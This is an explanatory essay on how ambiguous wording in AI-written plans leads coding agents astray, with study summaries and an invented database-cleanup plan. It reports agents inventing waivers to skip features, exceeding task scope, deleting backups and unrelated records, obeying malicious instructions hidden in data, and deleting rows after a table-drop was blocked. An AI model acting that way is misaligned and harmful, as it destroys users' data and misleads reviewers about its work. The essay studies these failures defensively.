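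The same limit applies to words with two meanings. A program for the order in *Frigaliment* could have checked the weight, the price and whether the goods were "chicken". It would have run without errors for both companies, because "chicken" would have been only a label for a yes-or-no value that somebody entered. Writing code forces people to decide how conditions fit together, but not what the words in those conditions mean.

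## What is known about ambiguity in AI-written plans

A programmer who encodes a statute must decide what any ambiguous passage means before the program can run. When an AI-written plan is ambiguous, the machine that carries it out makes that decision, often after a person has approved the wording.

Many coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, now have a plan mode. In this mode, the agent inspects the existing program, writes down the changes it intends to make and waits for approval. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that has only read-only tools while it plans. Users can assign different models to different phases of the work, so one model may write a plan and another may execute it.

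Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) point out in *WAYPOINT* that an AI-written plan has two readers, the developer who checks it and the agent that executes it. For example, a plan might include the step "Remove duplicate customers from the mailing list" when a customer named Ana is on the list twice. The developer approves the step, expecting one entry for Ana to remain, but the agent deletes both, which the developer did not mean to approve.

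### Plans that coding agents misread

*Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied three systems in which one agent writes a plan and another writes code from it, both using the same language model. The researchers took programming problems that each system could solve and had GPT-4o reword them without changing their meaning. They counted a reworded problem as failed only if all ten attempts at it failed. The systems failed 7.9% to 83.3% of the problems they had previously solved, depending on the system, the model and the set of problems. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers kept searching for rewordings that caused failures.

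Two developers then examined 150 of the more than 700 failures. In 113 of them (75.3%), the plan was logically correct but the coding agent implemented it wrongly. In another 23, the plan was wrong, and in 14, the original problem was ambiguous. The 75.3% is a share of the examined failures, not of all plans.

| What the coding agent got wrong | Share of the 113 | Example from a plan |
|---|---|---|
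| A key concept | 32.7% | "remove all duplicates" |
| A condition | 22.1% | Multiplying the signs of numbers, with no separate rule for zero |
| An edge case | 19.5% | An instruction to handle an empty substring, with no result specified |
| Complex logic | 15.9% | "sort the coordinates of each row by columns" |
| A phrase about quantity or position | 9.7% | "at least as much as" |

The duplicates problem has the same two readings as the mailing-list step. The correct program deletes every number that occurs more than once, but the coding agent kept one copy of each. Other rows are less clearly about ambiguity. For example, a plan that mentions an empty substring without specifying a result is missing information. If only the rows for key concepts and for quantity or position count as ambiguity, then ambiguity explains about 42% of the 113 failures, or roughly a third of all 150.

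Lyu and colleagues then put a monitor agent between the other two. The monitor explains the plan's key concepts and quantity phrases, splits up complicated steps and works through three edge cases. When the code is ready, the monitor compares it with the expanded plan and can send the code back once. Adding the monitor and running each problem in three wordings solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures.

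In one system, the repair method solved 83.9% of the failures between planner and coder but none of those caused by an ambiguous problem. A monitor can generate a more detailed explanation of a phrase, but it cannot determine which meaning the problem's author intended.

This study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which are several generations old, and newer models probably misread fewer plans. Nobody had to approve the plans either, so the study doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have questioned "remove all duplicates".

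### Plans written for review

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated requests for confirmation to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

The researchers built Waypoint, a tool that makes the agent write its plan for a reviewer. Two of its rules bear on ambiguity:

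- After finishing a draft, the agent rereads it to find assumptions that it used but did not state. For each assumption, it must cite evidence in the existing code, name a later check that will test the assumption, or explain what happens if it is false.
- Each phase of the plan ends with yes-or-no completion criteria. The agent must give a command or test and the expected result, or mark the criterion for a person to judge.

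A completion criterion can settle an ambiguity if it covers a case where the readings differ. For the mailing list, the criterion could be that a list with two entries for Ana must end up with one. The search for hidden assumptions is less dependable because it is done by the agent that made them. If the agent interpreted "duplicate" in only one way, it may find nothing to report. Felder and colleagues did not measure how many hidden assumptions this step finds or misses.

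In one comparison, sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the plan mode built into Claude Code or Codex. They made 20 requests for tests or other evidence with Waypoint and 6 with the built-in modes. They also made 15 corrections or additions to the software's behavior with Waypoint, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in modes. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

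Agents then carried out all 32 plans. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to the Waypoint plans, and 11 of the 18 in the plans from the built-in modes. The two sets of commitments differed in kind, so the comparison is rough. Six of the seven commitments they broke in the built-in modes were to run tests, do final checks or deliver the work step by step. Clearer wording might not have helped, because nothing suggests that the agents had read those commitments differently.

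### Recording ambiguities before coding

An agent can also list the unclear points itself and leave the decisions to a person. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. While planning, the agent had to record every place where the manual was ambiguous or left something out, and suggest a resolution. A human operator then decided how to resolve each one, and the decision became part of the plan.

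This resolved the ambiguities that were visible in advance. Many important ones appeared only during coding, when two features interacted or the agent had to make a concrete choice. The operator could sometimes settle these by running the original program, but most projects have no finished version to consult. Shafique and colleagues don't report how many ambiguities were found at each stage, so the share caught during planning is unknown.

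Agents also didn't always act on decisions in the plan. The plan for `less`, a text viewer, correctly identified a scrolling mechanism that several options needed, but the agent never built it. In other cases, agents skipped features, claiming that someone had waived them, although the plan contained no waiver and the operator had approved none.

### Do agents ask?

The Linux workflow required the agent to raise doubtful points, which agents often don't do unprompted. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 reports of software problems and found that models went ahead without asking questions unless the prompt told them to ask. Making them ask improved their results by up to 74%. The edited reports mostly lacked information, rather than having wording that could be read in two ways.

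*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 tasks with 1,131 planted obstacles. Of these obstacles, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. Given all the answers in advance, the models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 1% to 39%. The researchers chose obstacles that an agent could not guess its way past, so the drop should be smaller in ordinary work.

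In one of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Contradictions were the easiest to find from the text alone. A reviewer who reads a plan without looking at the files it will change may similarly miss many obstacles.

Current models can complete many more software jobs when they ask clarifying questions first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 paid software jobs and had agents question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when given the complete requirements. The agents had instructions to clarify critical details, so the test shows how useful their questions were, not whether they would have asked unprompted.

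ClarifyGPT, one of the methods that *CONTRA* (2026) uses for comparison, has a model write several programs from the same requirement, runs them on the same inputs and generates questions about differences in their behavior. This avoids questions whose answers would not change the program's behavior.

### Giving plans a stricter form

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's freedom to interpret the structure of a plan by adding keywords such as IF, GOTO and FORALL to steps written in ordinary English. The researchers had noticed that language models told to do something "for all" items often do it for only some of them. RunAgent turns a FORALL step into a separate step for each item.

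GPT-4o solved 58.3% of a set of calendar-scheduling problems directly, but only 46.9% when told to follow a plan. RunAgent, which also used GPT-4o, solved 81.1% with the same kind of plan. The improvement came from the whole system, which also checks each step against a list of constraints, so it doesn't measure the effect of the keywords alone.

FORALL can also resolve ambiguity of scope. "Email a manager about every late project" could mean emailing one manager about all the late projects or choosing a manager for each. Under FORALL, the agent chooses a manager separately for each project. But the keyword doesn't define "late", and a language model still decides whether the condition in an IF step is true.

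Some developers borrow sentence patterns from requirements engineering. In spec-driven development, they write a specification before the agent writes code. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), these specifications usually include requirements in the format of EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a set of sentence templates. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) describes one template for a response to an event and another for a response while the system is in a certain state. A requirement that fits a template can still be ambiguous. "When a payment fails, the system shall notify users with the mobile app" fits the event template, but it could mean notifying users through the app or notifying only the users who have it.

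*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) similarly criticizes the templates in spec-driven tools for not helping developers judge whether they have written clearly enough. It also reports that one team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. This reading is close to Bradner's definition of SHOULD, which allows exceptions for valid reasons, but an agent may make exceptions without a valid reason.

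### Four conditions for borrowing a method

Methods developed for requirements and contracts rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI-written plans. A method should carry over if:

- the failure comes from two readers interpreting the text differently;
- the text governs what the machine does;
- the author was careless rather than strategic;
- the readers resemble the people on whom researchers calibrated the method.

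Different readings of a plan cause some failures, as the duplicates problem shows. But skipped tests and missing information are also common, and checking a plan for second meanings won't stop an agent from skipping a test. Ambiguity may account for a larger share of failures as models improve, because a better model makes fewer mistakes with a clear plan but still can't tell which of two sensible meanings the reviewer approved.

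It is less certain that the text determines what the agent does. A court can enforce a contract, whereas Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe an agent's plan as "only advisory". They analyzed 21,120 runs in which agents were instructed to find a bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. When the researchers changed the instructions to put reproduction after the fix, one model often still reproduced the bug first. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured coding agents' compliance with 2,053 instructions written by developers. Compliance averaged 59.8%, and many instructions were either always or never followed.

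A plan's wording still has some influence. Agents in Liu and colleagues' study solved fewer problems without the plan, and leaving out an important step could do more harm than having no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved their results. The study's plans were also general procedures rather than plans a person had approved for a particular job. Agents using Waypoint kept nearly all their commitments. It seems reasonable to look for ambiguity in an approved plan, provided somebody also checks afterwards that the agent followed it.

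Most repairs depend on the author's help, so the assumption that the author is merely careless matters. A careless author who learns that a sentence has a second reading will say which one they meant. A strategic author might choose a sentence because the reviewer will see only its harmless reading, or might omit the risky step, leaving no sentence to flag. Much of the evidence fits carelessness, since the plans that Lyu and colleagues examined were usually sound but short on detail. The invented waivers that Shafique and colleagues report are more troubling, although the study doesn't establish why the agents claimed them. None of these studies tested a planner that had a reason to mislead its reviewer.

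The last condition concerns the readers. Researchers calibrated the tests for nocuous ambiguity on computing professionals, and the software projects that ambiguity didn't harm had teams with a shared background. Language models should share many human habits of interpretation because they learned from human writing, but rewordings that people judged to have the same meaning made the systems in Lyu and colleagues' study fail. The planner and the coder also misunderstood each other even though they used the same model, so using one model for both doesn't guarantee the same interpretation.

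Agents may also miss limits that a person would assume without being told. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to touch. It went beyond the task in 17.1% of cases without the statement and in none with it. Such actions can include deleting unrelated files, which few people would think they had permission to do. A panel of human reviewers could therefore agree on what a plan allows and still fail to predict what the agent will do.

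### Questioning the author

AI-written plans have an advantage over contracts and many specifications because the author is still available. A reviewer who doubts a step can ask about it before money depends on the answer.

The answer may not match what the agent does, though. In *SWE-Clar*, after each agent had finished questioning the client, two copies of it continued from the same conversation. One answered questions about the requirements, and the other wrote the software. Depending on the model, the software failed the tests for about 9% to 14% of the requirements that the first copy had explained correctly. Some of these failures were probably ordinary programming mistakes. The software also passed the tests for 34% to 68% of the requirements that the first copy had explained wrongly or failed to explain.

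A reviewer who asks what "remove duplicate customers" means should therefore add the answer to the plan, where the executing agent will see it. The reviewer should also have the agent try the step on a copy of the list that contains Ana twice.

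## The methods tried on one AI-written plan

In this invented example, a coding agent has written the following plan for an online shop's database, and a reviewer has to approve it before the agent carries it out.

1. Back up the customer and order tables that changed since March.
2. Delete inactive accounts and sessions older than 90 days.
3. If the migration fails, restore it and notify the team.
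4. All services should use a replica.
5. The old credentials will be revoked.
6. Only restart the payment service after the tests pass.

A session is a record that keeps a customer logged in on one device. A replica is a copy of a database that is updated to match the original. Credentials are the passwords and keys that programs use to connect to each other.

Every step of the plan contains a deliberate problem, so the plan can show which kinds of problem a method finds, but not how well the method would do on real plans. The table gives the results of applying six methods by hand.

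| Method | Catches | Misses | Flags needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-phrase list | A word near a problem in every step | "Inactive", "old", "the migration" | "And" in step 3, and most plural nouns |
| Duty-word and actor test | Nobody has to act in steps 4 and 5; step 6 may or may not require a restart | Modifiers and pronouns | Commands without a written subject |
| Defined terms | "Inactive", "the migration", "it", "old credentials", "the tests" | How the words group in steps 1 and 2 | "The payment service", if there is only one |
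| Modifier and scope checks | Steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 | What "it" refers to; who acts in step 5 | Whether "if the migration fails" also covers notifying the team |
| Independent readings | Any step that the readers interpret differently | Any meaning that they all overlook | One reader's mistake |
| Translation into code | Details that a command needs, such as what to restore | Choices that the programmer makes without noticing | Harmless choices, such as the backup's file name |

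### Word lists and duty words

SREE, which compares each word with ten lists, would raise nine flags on this plan, not counting any on plural nouns: "and" in steps 1, 2 and 3, "that" in step 1, "it" in step 3, "all" and "should" in step 4, "will" in step 5, and "only" in step 6. Every flag except the one on "and" in step 3 is close to a real problem. The plan also has seven plural nouns, and a flag on any of them except "services" would waste the reviewer's time.

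A flag on "and" in step 2 shows the reviewer where to look, but not that the step has four readings. Shorter lists find less, and none of the weak phrases Wilson gives as examples appears in the plan. NASA's ARM tool also recognises a requirement by a word such as "shall" or "must", so it would not count the plan's bare commands as requirements. QuARS would flag "after" in step 6, which leaves open how soon the restart must follow. But it has no check for passives, according to Fantechi and colleagues, so it would not flag step 5 for failing to say who revokes the credentials.

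The duty-word and actor test shows what is wrong with steps 4 and 5. "All services have a duty to use a replica" fails because a service is a program and can't have a duty. Somebody has to reconfigure the services. The word "should" could also mark an instruction, a recommendation or the agent's expectation of how the system will work. With the "shall cause" pattern from Adams's reference chart, the step becomes "The agent shall cause all services to use a replica". This gives the agent a duty but leaves the number of replicas unclear.

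In step 5, "will be revoked" may be an instruction to the agent or a prediction that somebody else will do it. An agent that takes it as a prediction leaves the old passwords working. Step 6 has a clear actor but is still ambiguous. It may require the agent to restart the service once the tests pass, or only forbid restarting it before then.

### Defined terms and references

The plan defines no terms, so a program that checks definitions would have nothing to compare. A reviewer can instead try to replace each pronoun, name and description with the thing it refers to. In step 3, the noun nearest to "it" is "the migration", but restoring a failed migration makes no sense. The agent may have meant the whole database or only the tables from step 1.

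"The migration" is a bigger problem, because no step performs a migration. The agent may have meant the whole plan or left out a step. This information is missing, so the reviewer has to ask an open question. The same check shows that the reviewer also needs a list of the old credentials and the name of the tests.

It also reveals a gap between steps 1 and 2. If "customer tables" means only tables of names and addresses, the agent will delete accounts and sessions that it has not backed up.

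### The four readings of step 2

Step 2 has a modifier on each side of "accounts and sessions". "Inactive" applies to the accounts and possibly the sessions, while "older than 90 days" applies to the sessions and possibly the accounts. *AMBROSIA* (2024), a collection of ambiguous questions about databases, has examples of each pattern, such as "work-for-hire editors and screenwriters" and "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts". Step 2 combines the two patterns, so it has four readings.

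Suppose the database has 250 inactive accounts, 200 of them older than 90 days. It also has 4,100 sessions older than 90 days, 4,000 of them inactive.

| "Inactive" covers | "Older than 90 days" covers | Accounts deleted | Sessions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Sessions | 250 | 4,100 |
| Accounts | Accounts and sessions | 200 | 4,100 |
| Accounts and sessions | Sessions | 250 | 4,000 |
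| Accounts and sessions | Accounts and sessions | 200 | 4,000 |

The readings differ on 50 accounts and 100 sessions. The 50 accounts belong to people who signed up in the past 90 days and may still come back. The 100 sessions are in use, so deleting them would log customers out, which is a nuisance but easy to fix.

Courts usually apply an adjective to the whole list that follows it, which gives 4,000 sessions. The legal canons would not settle the number of accounts, because the last-antecedent rule gives 250 and the series-qualifier canon gives 200.

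A definition can rule out some of the readings. The figures are based on "inactive" meaning unused for the past 30 days. If it meant unused for 90 days, no account less than 90 days old could be inactive, and the age limit would not affect the accounts. If the plan defined only "inactive account", the reviewer could infer that "inactive" doesn't apply to sessions.

The same checks find two readings of step 1, because "that changed since March" may apply to only the order tables or to both the order and customer tables. In step 4, the services may share one replica or have one each. In step 6, "only" may limit when the agent restarts the service, or it may mean that the agent must restart no other service.

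### Comparing independent readings

Two readers can each count the records that step 2 would delete and compare their numbers without discussing grammar. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, automate a similar comparison for questions about databases. One language model interprets the question, and another has to find a different interpretation that the wording supports. Their system, AIR, turns each interpretation into a query, runs the queries and, if the results differ, asks the user to choose. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", AIR finds two results if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs.

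For step 2, the system would have to count records instead of deleting them. It could then show the reviewer the four pairs of figures, which are easier to judge than a question about modifiers.

AIR ignores interpretations that give the same result on the current data. If every old session were inactive today, it would detect no ambiguity about the sessions. That is reasonable for a deletion that runs once, immediately, but not for one that runs every month. The second model can also miss a meaning. For a question about the experience a job needed, it missed that the database listed both minimum and preferred years.

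Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with access to the full database, AIR produced exactly the expected set of results for 216 of 440 questions. Some of the failures are debatable. One question asked for "all horror films and also list thriller films with a budget of 20 million". The expected answer applied the budget only to the thrillers, so AIR's answer counted as a failure because it also included the reading that applied the budget to both genres.

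Seeing alternative interpretations can help people notice ambiguities they would otherwise miss. In a test of *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a tool that shows several interpretations of a database question, four participants reported that they had not noticed the ambiguity until they saw the other interpretations. One of them then noticed another ambiguity, whether "lasting two hours" meant exactly two hours or longer.

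### Turning the plan into code

A programmer could write the last row of the table as two database commands:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE inactive AND age_days > 90;
DELETE FROM sessions WHERE inactive AND age_days > 90;
```

Removing the age condition from the first command raises the number of accounts to 250, and removing "inactive" from the second raises the number of sessions to 4,100. All four versions run without errors, and the programmer may write one without thinking of the other three.

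Code is more useful for step 3, because a restore command needs a named target instead of "it". Code for step 5 needs a list of credentials, but it may hide that the plan is unclear about who revokes them. Once the command is in the script, the agent revokes them, even if the security team was supposed to.

### Permission by every reading, duty by any

The agent needs a safe way to proceed while the reviewer considers the four readings. *Contra proferentem* goes against the drafter, which here is the agent. An adapted rule should therefore limit what the agent may destroy and extend what it must protect:

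- The agent may delete a record only if every plausible reading permits it.
- The agent must back up a table if any plausible reading requires it.

If D₁ to D₄ are the sets of records that the four readings of step 2 would delete, and B₁ and B₂ are the sets of tables that the two readings of step 1 would back up, then:

- Permitted deletions: D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ D₃ ∩ D₄
- Required backups: B₁ ∪ B₂

The agent may therefore delete 200 accounts and 4,000 sessions. It leaves the other 50 accounts and 100 sessions alone until the reviewer answers. In step 1, it backs up every customer table, changed or not, and the order tables that changed. Since "customer tables" could plausibly include the accounts and sessions, it backs those up too.

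The two halves of the rule differ because the mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the reviewer wants the 50 recent accounts deleted. Let L be the loss from deleting them wrongly, and W the cost of waiting for an answer when deletion was right. Deleting them now is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × L < p × W, or p > L / (L + W)

If a wrong deletion is 99 times as bad as waiting, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure that deleting is right. But if a missing backup is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the agent should make the backup even when the chance that it is needed is slightly above 1%.

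A database experiment supports the assumption that wrong deletions do serious harm. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran scripted mistakes on four widely used database systems. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes they could test on PostgreSQL destroyed protected records permanently. The minimum backup that the suppliers recommend was enough to recover every protected record on all four systems. A tested backup therefore lowers L. If a wrong deletion is then only four times as bad as waiting, 80% confidence is enough.

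*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions for managing servers and databases. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, the agents changed the wrong target or did more than necessary. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another test of coding agents, distinguishes deleting temporary files on request from deleting unrelated files in the same folder. The 50 accounts in step 2 are harder to classify because two readings include them and two do not. The adapted rule protects them whichever reading is right.

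The rule is only a temporary default, so the agent still has to ask about the remaining records, and agents can forget to ask. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, had an agent plan its questions about vague database requests. In one set of tasks, the agent planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. The researchers then stored the questions in a separate list and blocked the final answer until the agent had asked or deliberately removed each one. The share of known ambiguities that the agent asked about rose from 80.8% to 87.5%. For the shop's plan, a similar list could block the deletion of the remaining 150 records until the reviewer answers.

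### Where the asymmetry breaks down

Deleting a record is sometimes required, not just allowed. Suppose the 50 recent accounts belong to people who asked the shop to erase their data. Keeping the accounts would then be a mistake, and backing them up would create another copy of data the shop has promised to erase. The rule doesn't cover this case, because it is based on the assumption that deletion is risky and copying is safe.

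A backup can also do direct harm if it overwrites an older one or fills the disk. Lack of space can put the backup itself at risk. When Kaya and colleagues asked small language models to free space on a database, the models sometimes deleted the backup copy of the orders table. Another task listed the tables that the application used, leaving out the backup copy, and ended "Remove anything else." On three of the database systems, the agents destroyed protected records in that copy in more than 80% of the trials. The rule would forbid deleting the copy only if someone thought of reading "anything else" as excluding backups, as a cautious reader might.

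Restoring a backup can repair a mistake, but it also erases any changes made since the backup. In the experiment, nobody had added legitimate records between the backup and the mistake, so restoring it lost nothing. If the shop's migration fails an hour after the backup, restoring the order tables would erase the orders placed in that hour. If the agent also restored the accounts and sessions, it would undo step 2. It is therefore sensible to make a backup if any reading requires one, but not to restore it on the same basis.

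Sometimes the readings have no action in common, so the rule permits nothing and the agent has to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the instruction "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. Duties can also conflict, as in step 4, where the services cannot all share one replica and each have a separate one.

The rule also depends on which readings count as plausible. A reviewer who includes every far-fetched meaning will permit almost nothing.

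### Checking the script against preconditions

A different kind of check compares the script with each tool's preconditions, the conditions for using it. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, describes a language for writing them. For example, a payment tool might accept a transfer only if the amount is above zero and either within the user's limit or recorded in a log as approved. Software can check preconditions while the script runs or, in some cases, before it starts. Checking before the start is safer for a script that deletes things, because a check that fails partway through may come after the damage is done.

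The table applies four invented preconditions to a first version of the shop's script.

| Tool | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The table has a backup, and the script deletes no more than 5,000 records | Fails, because step 1 backs up only customers and orders |
| Restore | The script names a backup and a target | Fails, because "it" gives no target |
| Revoke | No running service uses the credential | Fails, because the payment service uses an old one until step 6 restarts it |
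| Restart | The log records a successful test run | Passes, even if the tests ran before the migration |

The failure on "revoke" shows that steps 5 and 6 are in the wrong order, so customers could not pay until the restart. No search for ambiguity would find this error, because it would remain even if the wording were clear.

Once the programmer has added the missing backups, the deletion meets every condition under all four readings of step 2. A script that follows the widest reading deletes 250 + 4,100 = 4,350 records, still below 5,000. If the reviewer meant the narrowest reading, that script deletes 50 accounts and 100 sessions too many without breaking any condition.

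Database permissions have the same weakness. Kaya and colleagues also tested agents whose permissions let them delete individual records but not whole tables. On PostgreSQL, agents lost original records in 21 of 432 trials, whether or not this restriction applied. They made some of these deletions because they followed malicious instructions hidden in the data. In one task, the database blocked agents from emptying or removing a table, and in 6 of 36 paired trials they then deleted records from it instead, which their permissions allowed.

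A stricter precondition can require the exact numbers the reviewer approved. If those are 200 accounts and 4,000 sessions, the other three readings will fail the check, but a script that selects the wrong 200 accounts will still pass. Marron acknowledges a similar problem in the payment example, where an unapproved transfer can pass if it happens to match an approved one, and one approval can cover two payments. For the shop, a list of the approved account numbers would prevent this error, but the reviewer would have to trust or check the list.

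### The rewritten plan

Suppose the agent is to carry out the plan on 1 December 2026, and the reviewer has settled the open questions. The reviewer wants the narrowest deletion and a single shared replica. "The migration" turns out to be a script that the agent forgot to include, and "only" in step 6 was about timing. The plan can then read:

The agent shall carry out these steps in order.

1. Back up every table in the shop database to the backup server.
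2. Of the records created before 2 September 2026 and not used on or after 1 November 2026, delete the 200 accounts and the 4,000 sessions. If either count differs, delete nothing and ask the reviewer.
3. Run migrate.sql. If migrate.sql reports an error, stop and ask the database team whether to restore the step 1 backup.
4. Configure every service to read from replica-1.
5. Run the payment tests. If every test passes, restart the payment service. Otherwise, stop.
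6. Revoke the three credentials listed in old-keys.txt.

Step 1 now covers every reading of the original, so nobody has to decide what a customer table is. This assumes that the server has enough space. The agent should also have no permission to delete files there. Kaya and colleagues recount that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The company got its data back only because the provider had its own copies.

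In step 2, fixed dates replace "older than 90 days" and "inactive", so the meaning does not change if the agent starts a day late. If a customer logs in to one of the 200 accounts before the agent starts, the count changes and the agent has to ask. Step 3 no longer requires an automatic restore, because the database team may prefer to repair the migration and keep the latest orders. It is still unclear whether "reports an error" includes a warning. The reviewer could settle this by naming the error codes.

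Rewriting the plan roughly doubled its length, from 51 words to 104. The requirements that de Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote grew by a similar proportion. About half of the plan's 53 extra words are in step 2, while the steps on backups, replicas and credentials each grew by one word. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer needs about 13 more seconds to read the longer version.
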